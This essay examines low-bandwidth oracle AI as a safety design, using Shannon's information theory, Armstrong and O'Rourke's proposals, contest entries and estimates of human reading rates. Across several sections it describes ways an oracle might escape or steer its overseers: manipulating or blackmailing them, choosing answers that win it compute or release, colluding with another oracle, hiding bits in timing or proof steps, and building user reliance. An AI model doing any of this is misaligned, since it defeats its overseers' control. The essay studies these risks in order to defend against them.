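# Low-bandwidth oracle AI and the human reader as a safety limit

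## Question-answering AI and how much an answer can carry

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. The idea is appealing because a system that only answers questions looks easier to control than one that trades shares or runs machinery. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

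Much ordinary chatbot use already looks like this. The United Nations University's summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts 49% of messages under "asking", where the user wants advice or information, and 40% under "doing", where the user wants the chatbot to perform a task such as drafting a document. Only "asking" comes close to oracle use in the strict sense. OpenAI still sorts messages into these categories in its *Signals individual data*, which it updated in October 2026.

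Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. For an oracle, the only such channel is its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suppose that the box is perfect, with no stray network connections or software flaws, and point out that a risk remains because people read the answers and act on them. A capable enough oracle might trick its controllers, feign benevolence, or bribe or blackmail them. Its answers might also gradually change the world in ways that lead to its release. They admit that this risk is hard to model. The only trials they mention are informal role-plays, in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. They therefore make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible message leads to release and that an oracle built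 to maximise its reward will choose it.

An oracle's answers can also change the world when nobody intends harm. In a small simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke had an oracle predict the profits of 26 invented companies whose investors and customers heard the predictions. Each company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The numbers are made up, but stock tips can affect companies in the same way.

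Suppose a foundation has 1,024 research proposals and money for one, and asks an oracle which to fund. (Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar question and suggest also funding a randomly drawn project, to compare with the oracle's choice.) Suppose also that one of the proposals, if funded, would give the oracle far more computing power some years later. The oracle could bring that about just by naming that proposal, without threats or flattery. Choosing answers so that the world moves towards an outcome the AI favours is called steering, and the obvious question is how much room an answer leaves for it.

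### Counting choices

The standard measure of how much an answer can carry comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon set aside what messages mean and counted how many different ones the sender could have picked. The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among m equally likely options carries log2(m) bits, which is the number of times the list can be halved before one option remains. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries 1 bit, a choice among 16 options carries 4 bits, and a choice among 1,024 proposals carries 10 bits.

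The amount of information sent does not depend on the length of the message. In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver describes a sender whose only possible messages are the word "Yes" and the whole King James Bible. The sender is choosing between two messages, so the choice carries one bit. Weaver writes that information in this sense has more to do with what you could say than with what you do say.

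The foundation can use this by having its own staff write a forty-page dossier on each proposal before the oracle sees the question. The oracle then answers by selecting one of the dossiers. The director receives forty pages, but the oracle has contributed only ten bits. If the oracle wrote the forty pages itself, it would choose every word, and its answer would carry many thousands of bits.

Options are rarely equally likely, and for that case Shannon defined entropy, the average information per message:

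H = −Σ p log2(p)

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose everyone at the foundation gives one well-known proposal a 50% chance of being the oracle's answer and spreads the other 50% evenly over the remaining 1,023. Hearing the favourite's name then conveys 1 bit and hearing any other name about 11, which averages out at 6 bits instead of 10. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, and that maximum, log2(m), is the figure that matters for safety. An oracle bent on steering has no reason to keep to the frequencies that people expect of it.

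### Why letters and bits come apart

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each letter of written English would carry 4.7 bits. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) showed that the figure is much lower when the patterns of the language are included. Accounting for how common each letter is, with E common and Q rare, lowers it to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Using word frequencies gives 2.62 bits per letter.

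Shannon used human subjects to study the longer-range patterns. Each subject guessed a passage one letter at a time and was told the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 (69%) correctly. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could still continue in several ways. A reader learns nothing new from a letter they would have guessed anyway. From experiments like this, with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter.

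Later estimates are similar. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists Shannon's bounds of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, a range of 1.25 to 1.35 that Cover and King obtained from gambling on the text, and 1.46 that Teahan and Cleary obtained by compressing it. Language models can now be used in place of human guessers. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues ran a large model over 925 short stories and measured 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or a piece of one.)

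A fair working figure is 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, though it varies with the length and kind of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting slightly more predictable with more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and that poems are harder to predict than web pages. Machine-written prose doesn't seem to carry more information per character than human prose. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long passages by GPT-5 and 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg, using a method that tends to give lower numbers than the others here.

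At 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, a 3,000-letter page of ordinary English normally carries about 3,000 to 4,500 bits. An oracle that could put any letter anywhere could fit about 14,000 bits on the same page, so a designer who caps answers by length should assume 4.7 bits per letter, and more if digits and punctuation are allowed. With short codes, length can overstate how much an answer carries. If the foundation numbers its proposals 0001 to 1024, an answer such as "0417" has four digits, which could carry 13.3 bits if every combination were allowed. Only 1,024 of the 10,000 combinations name a proposal, so the answer carries ten bits.

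### What gets through

A channel is the medium a message travels over, and its capacity is the most information it can carry reliably, per use or per second. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol can carry 5 bits, so a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second, though its messages may carry less.

Noise lowers the figure, and by more than one might guess. Shannon imagines 1,000 binary digits a second going down a line that flips one in every hundred. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. The receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, however, and that doubt costs something too; the true rate is 919. The general rule is to take the uncertainty about the message before anything arrives and subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The modern name for the difference is mutual information:

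I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the channel's input, Y is its output, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Capacity is the largest I(X; Y) the sender can achieve.

The formula also applies when Y is not a received message. For example, X can be the proposal the oracle names and Y the proposal the foundation funds. If the director always obeys the oracle, the mutual information is the full 10 bits. If the director reads the answer carefully but then draws lots, it is zero. If the director obeys half the time and draws lots otherwise, it is about 4 bits rather than 5 because, as with the noisy line, someone who sees only the funded proposal cannot tell whether it came from the oracle or the lots.

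Mutual information, however, measures how closely two things are associated, not whether one causes the other. If an oracle correctly guesses what the director has already decided, the mutual information is still 10 bits, even though the answer had no effect on the decision. To isolate the oracle's influence, one must vary the answer at random and see whether the decision changes with it.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

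Much of the argument over oracles depends on a speed, but people often mean different speeds. They may mean the rate at which the AI writes, the reading rate (the information a person takes in from text per second, which psychologists have measured), or the rate at which the output changes what happens. Say the foundation's director wants reasons as well as a name, and the oracle writes a hundred pages in the time the director needs to read one. At one bit per letter, the oracle has written about 300,000 bits and the director has taken in about 3,000 at best. The foundation then funds one proposal out of 1,024, so its decision can reflect at most 10 bits of that information.

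Weaver made a similar distinction in 1949 between how accurately symbols arrive, how well they convey the meaning, and how far the meaning affects what the receiver does. He also noted that any limit on the first limits the other two. Similarly, what happens in the world cannot depend on an answer more closely than the reader's state of mind does, as long as the answer can affect the world only through that reader.

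Experiments on advice give some idea of how much AI output changes decisions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw a randomly assigned AI recommendation, either a fixed aggressive portfolio or a fixed conservative one, and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Half the participants also received a short written rationale, which made no detectable difference.

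In Shannon's terms, the choice between those two portfolios was a single bit, and it visibly changed how much risk people took on. Bits measure how many alternatives the oracle can choose from, not the consequences of its choice.

A whole conversation can also fail to change a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and neither AI nor human advice changed their decisions. The model was instructed to discuss only the donation decision and was given no side to argue for, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI that is trying to steer people would perform. *Tailored to you* (2026), however, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after twenty-minute conversations, though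 these self-reports are weaker evidence than a choice with money at stake.

### Where the positions part

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that designers should build low-bandwidth oracles, which must pick an answer from a short list or keep it below a set length, because an answer with few bits leaves little room for manipulation. Others think such limits are unnecessary because people read so slowly that their reading speed already limits how much any AI can convey. Still others hold that both kinds of limit fail under automatic execution, when a machine carries out the AI's output without a person having read and understood it.

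They disagree about how far reading alone can change what a person does. They also disagree about whether a few bits are enough to steer a decision, given that ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 proposals, and about whether people check what they approve or would approve it without checking even if the output came more slowly.

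## The case for limiting the length or choice of answers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed throttling an oracle's output, at the extreme to the words "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Their worry was social manipulation, for which three fixed words leave very little room. In bits, the oracle gets log2(3), about 1.6, per question, where a page of prose would give it thousands. The price is usefulness, since such an oracle can't explain its answer or suggest anything its users haven't already thought of. (The word "undetermined" also lets it withhold an answer, and repeated refusals can steer people too.)

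The limit holds only if the oracle can convey information only through its words. If it can answer at any second within an hour, its choice of second can convey up to 11.8 bits to anyone who notes the time, several times what the word itself carries. A simple program can easily prevent this by holding every answer until the hour is up.

### Taking the escape answer off the list

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the idea into a design with stated conditions. They describe a question as a very small Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state and may earn a reward. After receiving a question, the oracle picks one output from a set o1, o2, …, on, e. Most of the outputs end the episode with some ordinary reward. The output e leads to release and earns the maximum reward, so the oracle picks it whatever the question was. The model does not depend on how e works.

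The low-bandwidth oracle is the same model without e: the oracle can choose only from an allowed list L of m answers. It would still take e if it could. The restriction does nothing to improve its motives and doesn't rely on them. (The companion design in the same paper, the counterfactual oracle, works on the motives instead, by paying a reward only when nobody reads the answer.)

So much depends on whether e is really off the list. People can write the list themselves and check every item, as the foundation's staff could with their 1,024 dossiers. For an oracle that can give general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing anything shorter. This is a much weaker safeguard, because a length limit is also a list of allowed answers, but one that nobody has read. If K is 21 bits, the list contains every string of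 20 bits or fewer, about two million of them, and the only reason to think them all harmless is the estimate of K.

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't say how to make that estimate. Two years later, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. One entry in the *Contest* (2019) proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to inflict significant harm on humanity if it were malevolent. The entrant thought the reply might set an upper limit, because if the oracle lied, people would probably not want to read any of its answers. But a malevolent oracle would presumably give a high number, and people might not find out that it was false until the oracle had harmed them.

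### Settling up before the next question

Taking e off the list does little good if the oracle can spell it out over several answers. An oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that people settle it before they ask the next question. The oracle then gains nothing from influencing later questions. If the foundation settles the reward after one year, for example, the oracle gains nothing by naming the proposal that would bring it computing power in five years.

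Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a worked example of why the length of the relationship matters. A user follows the oracle's advice some fraction of the time, and the oracle's messages can raise that fraction. The oracle's reward is the user's approval, which is higher when the user already relies on the oracle. In each round the oracle can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. The worse answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If given in the first round, it also raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session, these gains total 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. A 16-round session has one more later round, which brings the total to 0.102, so building reliance then increases the oracle's overall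 reward.

Oberman's example has only three possible messages, no more than the 2012 proposal allowed, so a short list doesn't protect users by itself. Someone vetting the list could remove the message that builds reliance, but only if they recognised it. Short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, but they don't help with a user who already trusts the oracle or reverse anything that earlier advice has changed.

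Another difficulty is training an oracle to care only about the current episode, a property known as myopia. In the discussion under *Contest*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to arguments of the form "manipulation doesn't raise the reward, so the model won't manipulate". Training selects a model that performs well on the training data, but this doesn't settle what the model is trying to achieve. Another participant added that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't distinguish between a model that cares about one episode's reward and a model that cares about the reward across many. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes myopia as quite likely necessary for safety. It also argues that an oracle blind to the effects of its own predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make one more likely through training.

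Designers can write the episodic condition into the reward but may not know whether the oracle has adopted it. An inspected list of answers avoids this problem because it restricts a badly motivated oracle as much as a good one.

### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they score it, so the answer can affect its own score. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples asks which company on a stock exchange will perform best over the next week. The reward is

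R(o) = (m − r(o)) / (m − 1)

where r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle named. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. Suppose that, left alone, company A would rise 5% and company B 4%, and that investors who hear the oracle's pick push it up by another 2 points. If the oracle names A, A comes first with 7%. If it names B, B comes first with 6% against A's 5%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the oracle can choose between them on other grounds. If 64 companies would have finished within 2 points of the top, it has six bits to use as it likes at no cost to itself.

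The remedy is to choose questions carefully. The safest in this respect are those whose answer stays the same whether or not anyone knows it. A contest entrant suggested asking whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a set time, and designed a reward for the answer. With a threshold of 10%, a correct "yes" earns 9, a false alarm loses 1 and a "no" earns nothing, so "yes" has a positive expected reward only if the oracle estimates the chance of an earthquake at above 10%.

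Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept questions that they call top answer preserving. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, for the case in which the oracle says nothing. A question qualifies if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where both sides range over the answers o′ in L. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent must still be best when it speaks. If investors added only half a point to the company named, A would beat B whichever of them the oracle chose, and B could no longer make itself the right answer. Armstrong's version of the stock question in *Contest* has the programmer invest in the chosen company discreetly, which would help to keep the push small.

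The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Advice about conflicts can go wrong in a similar way. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that gives a defender enough information to sabotage the attacker first. The advice swaps the two sides' roles, and it is then unclear which side the AI should help.

### Scoring a recommendation

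Many useful questions have no result that anyone can look up afterwards. If the foundation funds only the project the oracle names, it learns how that project did and nothing about the others. One suggestion is therefore to fund a randomly drawn project as well. Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. *Contest* has a simpler version, in which the oracle chooses among a million AI safety projects and earns its reward if, after a year, the judges think its choice did better than the random one.

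Comparing a project with one random rival is enough, on average, to score it. If the judges always recognise the better project, the project that truly ranks r-th out of m beats a random rival with probability (m − r)/(m − 1), which is the same formula as the stock-market reward. Funding two projects therefore gives the oracle the same average incentive as funding all 1,024 and ranking them.

But the incentive is weak near the top of the ranking. The hundredth best of 1,024 projects would still beat its rival about 90% of the time, so an oracle with some other reason to favour that project would lose little by naming it.

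If people know the oracle chose a project, judges may also favour it, and those running it may try harder. One contest entrant dealt with this by hiding the oracle's ranking. The oracle ranks a million experiments, and a program picks three at random for people to carry out. Independent experts rank the three results before anyone learns the oracle's ranking, and the oracle scores only if the two rankings agree. Hiding the ranking doesn't improve the experts' judgment, however. Another entrant, who proposed asking the oracle which part of a research plan most deserved further thought, admitted that scoring answers by the researchers' own ratings would reward apparent insight over actual insight.

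### Two safe halves

Suppose designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this example to show how oracles could collude. Each oracle's 32 possible messages may all be harmless, but the reader sees one of 1,024 possible pairs. If one of those pairs leads to release, each oracle can send its half and both collect the maximum reward. They may not need to communicate if each can work out what the other will send.

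The scheme is safe if people can check the first half by itself, because they can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If the halves can be judged only together, the first oracle's reward must wait for the second oracle's answer, and both stand to gain from a joint release. The foundation could therefore sort the proposals into 32 fields of 32 and ask which field is most promising, provided that it can judge that answer before asking about the proposals within the field. If each judgement takes a year, the inquiry takes two. The foundation shouldn't ask for the first five bits of a proposal's serial number, because they mean nothing alone.

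Some entrants in *Contest* proposed running several oracles and comparing their answers, because they expected honest oracles to agree and dishonest ones to lie in different ways. Another participant replied that there might be a single most profitable lie, in which case the dishonest oracles would also agree.

### The counting bound

The best argument for a short list doesn't depend on how clever the oracle is. Let h1 be the probability that the first answer on the list causes harm if people receive it, h2 the same for the second answer, and so on up to hm. If people drew an answer at random from the list, the probability of harm would be the average:

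p = (h1 + h2 + … + hm) / m

The sum in brackets therefore equals m × p. None of its terms is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum:

h(worst) ≤ m × p

The counting bound is that the worst of m answers is at most m times as likely to cause harm as one picked at random. An oracle can reach this bound only if all the harm is in one answer. If p is one in a million, the figures are as follows.

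| Bits per answer | Answers on the list | Worst-case chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no guarantee |

The bound holds even if the dangerous answer changes from day to day in ways that only the oracle understands, as long as the oracle doesn't control what kind of day it is. In that case, p is an average over days as well as answers. If people read two answers together, they have to count pairs of answers, so two five-bit oracles belong in the ten-bit row.

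The weak point of this argument is the estimate of p. If one of the 1,024 proposals is certain to end in disaster, p is already about 0.1% and the bound rises to 100%. For p to be one in a million with a list of that length, even the worst proposal can have at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Experiments are unlikely to establish this. By a common statistical rule of thumb, ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million random draws without any harm. The estimate has to come from judgement about what the options are and what usually happens when people choose among them blindly. If people would act more boldly on an answer because they believe an oracle chose it, p must be the rate of harm from random answers given that belief.

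With free text there is no obvious list to draw from, so p depends on what counts as random text. If random text means random keystrokes, a message of 300 letters and spaces is nearly always gibberish and p is tiny, but there are about 2^1426 possible messages, too many for any defensible value of p to offset. Drawing from ordinary English instead cuts the number of likely messages to somewhere between 2^300 and 2^450. The bound is still useless, though, because that number is still huge and p is higher, since ordinary sentences can mislead people or give them dangerous ideas.

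One entry in *Contest* gives a version of the bound that works better for text. The designers choose a default probability distribution over strings, restricted to the possible answers. The oracle must then prove to a simple checking program that it will give no string more than c times its default probability. If text drawn from the default causes harm with probability p, the oracle's text does so with probability at most c × p, and each doubling of c gives the oracle one more bit. The entrant warned against raising c step by step until the oracle answers, because an oracle that cooperates with itself across episodes could keep refusing and gain another bit each time. The entrant also argued that random choice is sometimes a poor standard of safety. For example, careful people might find a harmless program among those that predict a sequence well, where a random draw would not.

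A simple way to apply this is to have a trusted writer produce 1,024 drafts and let the oracle pick one, so that the oracle contributes only ten bits, as with the dossiers. The chance that any of the drafts is harmful is at most 1,024 times the writer's rate of harmful drafts. If that rate is one in 10,000, the bound is about 10%, far above the 0.1% in the table.

### Value per bit

A 2022 proposal applied similar accounting to the testing of advanced AI inside a box. Researchers learn about the system from its output, but the system can use the same output to manipulate them. The proposal therefore suggests ranking tests by their scientific value per bit. Researchers would begin with automated tests that return a percentage. If the system passed, they would move on to experiments with more output, and then to tools for inspecting its internal workings, coarse ones before fine ones. They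 would leave out any test whose expected risk of manipulation per bit outweighed its expected benefit.

A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values and so carries at most 6.7 bits, while a hundred pages of transcripts might carry 300,000. By this measure the transcripts would have to be about 45,000 times as informative to rank equally. The authors conclude that when a model is capable enough, a team should by default remove interpretability tools and researchers, because each extra person who reads the output is another person the AI might win over. They admit that this is counterintuitive.

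Ranking outputs by value per bit treats every bit as equally risky, which doesn't fit well with the counting bound. Under that bound, each extra bit doubles the worst-case risk, so the tenth bit adds as much risk as the first nine together. The ranking therefore favors longer outputs too much, at least until the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The authors doubt that raw bits are the most accurate measure. The same number of bits can be more or less risky depending on how fast people have to examine them, because people tend to make better-calibrated decisions when they have time to think. They look favourably on an oracle that answers only multiple-choice questions, with many experts checking each answer patiently. The benefit of extra time must depend on what there is to check. A director with a month to consider the answer "0417" can read that dossier closely and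 find out who would benefit from the project, but the four digits don't show why the oracle chose that project.

### What people found to ask

The entries in *Contest* are some evidence of how useful an oracle could be under these limits, although they are proposals and Armstrong alone judged them. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong split the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions between two forum users, William_S and Wei_Dai.

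William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought about what might be wrong with the plan, and the oracle picks one. They pick another at random, spend the same amount of time on both and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. With 32 lines of thought on the list, the answer carries only five bits, but it could be very valuable if one of them leads to a fatal flaw that everyone had missed.

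Wei_Dai proposes that the oracle predict where the police could find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. Each answer gives map coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, look further if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime they uncover is. This is a multiple-choice question only in a loose sense. If the list of possible answers covers the world's land in ten-metre squares, with sixteen places to look in each, an answer carries about 44 bits. For the counting bound to guarantee anything, a random search would have to cause harm less than once in 24 trillion times.

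Other entries used even more. One asked the oracle which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster and allowed any combination, which comes to one bit per neighbourhood. The scheme with a million experiments finally reveals the oracle's ten favourites, in random order, and that alone is about 178 bits. (In another entry, machinery carried out the oracle's output directly, to save time.)

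The need to score answers ruled out more questions than the bit limit did. Armstrong turned down a batch that included "Which global risk is neglected?" because a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of possible answers, and he asked for a way to work out the score by the end of the episode. Someone else suggested asking whether to release an AI that people were convinced was aligned. That question has only two possible answers, but another participant saw no obvious way to reward a correct judgement and warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." A question about which private company would run prisons with the least reoffending could be scored clearly, but only after eight years. The contest's rules forbid asking an oracle anything else until the episode ends, so that oracle would answer one question in eight years. One participant concluded that relatively few questions are both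 valuable to ask and possible to judge.

Armstrong also gave $150 to the user cousin_it for finding a flaw in oracles whose periods of prediction overlap. A hostile AI that arises later could pass messages back through a chain of predictions. That requires long answers, but cousin_it described a milder version for short ones. Suppose people ask an oracle to choose the best of several actions, one of which would stop a hostile AI from arising. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward before the episode ended, the oracle would get more reward by recommending a different action. Shortening the list doesn't prevent this unless people happen to remove every option that lets the hostile AI arise.

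Several entrants wanted mathematical proofs, which a computer can check without any judges. Armstrong replied to one of them that a correct proof can still hide a message in unnecessary steps. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* avoids this by having the checking program discard the proof and report only whether it was correct, so people receive a single bit. The method extends to any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if it receives the right evidence. One example is whether a delivery company can complete all its rounds in a day. A "yes" from the checker is reliable even if the AI is hostile. Without one, people can't tell whether the answer is "no" or the AI failed to supply a proof, perhaps on purpose. They also have to know in advance exactly which theorem to prove, and in much research working that out is the hard part.

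## The case that the human reader is already the limit

Restricting an oracle to short lists makes it much less useful. If people read so slowly that an oracle can't do them much harm anyway, the restriction gains designers nothing, and they might as well let the oracle write at length.

Nobody seems to have published this as an argument against answer limits. The closest published argument, in Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), is about brain implants. Elon Musk hopes that Neuralink's implants will let people exchange information with computers much faster than they can by typing. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well. A faster connection doesn't help if the brain is the slow part. By the same reasoning, limiting an oracle's bandwidth makes no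 difference until the limit is below the rate at which the brain can take in information.

### From the page to the decision

The mathematical part of the argument is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the oracle's answer, Y what the reader takes in from it, and Z what the reader then does. The premise is that the answer affects Z only through Y. In other words, two answers that leave the reader in exactly the same state of mind lead to the same behaviour, or to the same odds of each behaviour if the reader tosses a coin. Then

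I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

so the reader's actions can't reflect the answer by more bits than the reader took in.

The proof is short. One can split the information that X gives about Y and Z together in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z)

I(X; Z|Y) is how much an observer who already knew the reader's state of mind could still learn about the reader's behaviour from the answer. The premise makes it zero. I(X; Y|Z) is never negative. Since both lines equal the same quantity, I(X; Y) equals I(X; Z) plus I(X; Y|Z), so it is at least as large as I(X; Z).

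For example, suppose the oracle recommends one of four proposals, two medical and two in engineering, which takes two bits. The director reads the answer in a hurry and remembers only that it was one of the medical ones, which is one bit. Later thought, analysis or discussion with colleagues won't recover the other bit unless somebody looks at the answer again.

Reading takes time. If R is the most information the reader can take in per second and T is the number of seconds spent reading, the whole argument fits on one line:

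I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ R × T

The premise fails if the answer can affect the world without passing through the director's mind, as when the director pastes it into a computer without reading it. It also fails if the oracle and the director share a source of information. If both follow the news about a malaria outbreak, the oracle may recommend a malaria project and the director may fund it without opening the answer. X and Z then share information although Y is empty. Conditioning every term on W, whatever both of them knew beforehand, fixes the second problem, and the same proof then gives I(X; Z|W) ≤ I(X; Y|W).

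### Measuring people in bits per second

Applying the theorem requires a value for R, and the best-known candidate is Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second. They take a task with a clear standard of success and work out how many alternatives a person chooses among each second. An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute strikes about ten keys a second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Random letters each carry more information, but typists copy them much more slowly.

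Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One recent record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which hardly requires quick hands. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. One memory champion recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study (4.9 bits per second), and another memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds (17.7 bits per second).

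Speech has a higher information rate. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. They multiplied each person's syllables per second by the average information per syllable in that language. A Vietnamese syllable carries 8.0 bits and a Basque one 4.8, but people tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, and the rates cluster around 39 bits per second.

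That figure takes little context into account, because Coupé and colleagues calculated how predictable each syllable is from the one before it in the same word and ignored the rest of the sentence. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model given over half a minute of the preceding talk. In their example, "protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is not very surprising in a sentence about why people should eat more fish. With context included, English conversation carried about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second, a third of Coupé and colleagues' estimate. Bergey and DeDeo stress that this is an average for casual talk and not a limit on speech, and some seconds of conversation carried far more.

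Zheng and Meister estimate reading speed from eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters. That is 28 to 45 letters per second or, at one bit per letter, 28 to 45 bits per second. The calculation leaves out the time spent moving between spots and rereading difficult sentences, so 45 letters per second is fast. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give a non-fiction reading speed of 238 words per minute, or about 24 characters per second including spaces. At 1 to 1.5 bits per character, that is 24 to 36 bits per second. They also cite an estimate of 18 bits per second for text. Speed reading reaches about 60 characters per second, but comprehension suffers.

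### Which number belongs in the formula

The figure of 10 bits per second is based on observed behavior, such as a typist's output, which can be checked against the manuscript. The figure of 28 to 45 bits per second is the rate at which a text supplies information to someone who takes in every letter, and it was calculated without testing how much the reader absorbed. A safety argument should use the higher figure for R, because an underestimate could understate the oracle's influence.

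The lower figure instead limits how fast people can act on what they have read. At 10 bits per second, an expert typist would need nearly three hours to express the 100,000 bits that a person can read in an hour. This gives little protection when the reader has months to act. Restricting the reader's options protects more, because a choice among 1,024 proposals can reflect at most 10 bits of the answer, however long it is. But the rest of the answer can still affect what the director does outside that choice, such as talking to friends and voting.

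Both figures are rates for ordinary material, which can be lower than channel capacity, the rate for the best possible input. Zheng and Meister give the example of a typist copying a manuscript that repeats one letter forever, who conveys almost no information at any speed. An oracle doesn't have to write ordinary English. If people could read at 28 to 45 letters per second when any letter might follow any other, they would take in about 130 to 210 bits per second.

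They probably can't. Random letters slow typists down, and the card memorisers, who faced a perfectly unpredictable sequence, reached only 17.7 bits per second. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) describes a more direct test. People responded to a sequence of stimuli in which some transitions were more surprising than others, and each extra bit of surprise added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. That is about 31 bits per second for the extra information, close to the reading estimates, although the task was very different. Reaction times also varied consistently even when every transition carried the same number of bits, so the information in a sequence is only a rough guide to what a person gets from it.

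### The dispute over ten bits

Several people have objected to the 10-bit figure, and some objections matter more for oracles than others. Xie and Alanwar report that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. Standing up or recovering from a stumble involves many signals that a typing test doesn't measure. This objection matters little for oracles, because reading an answer and deciding what to do about it are deliberate. Zimmer (2024), writing in the New York Times, quotes Sauerbrei as calling the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

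Text might also change people in ways they don't notice, which is more worrying. Zheng and Meister consider a version of this for vision. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Even if the kittens learned the pattern perfectly, they learned only that lines fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits of information. The example shows that a lasting change in the brain may need very little information. This fits the theory that brains take in information slowly, but it also suggests that low bandwidth may not prevent a clever oracle from changing its reader.

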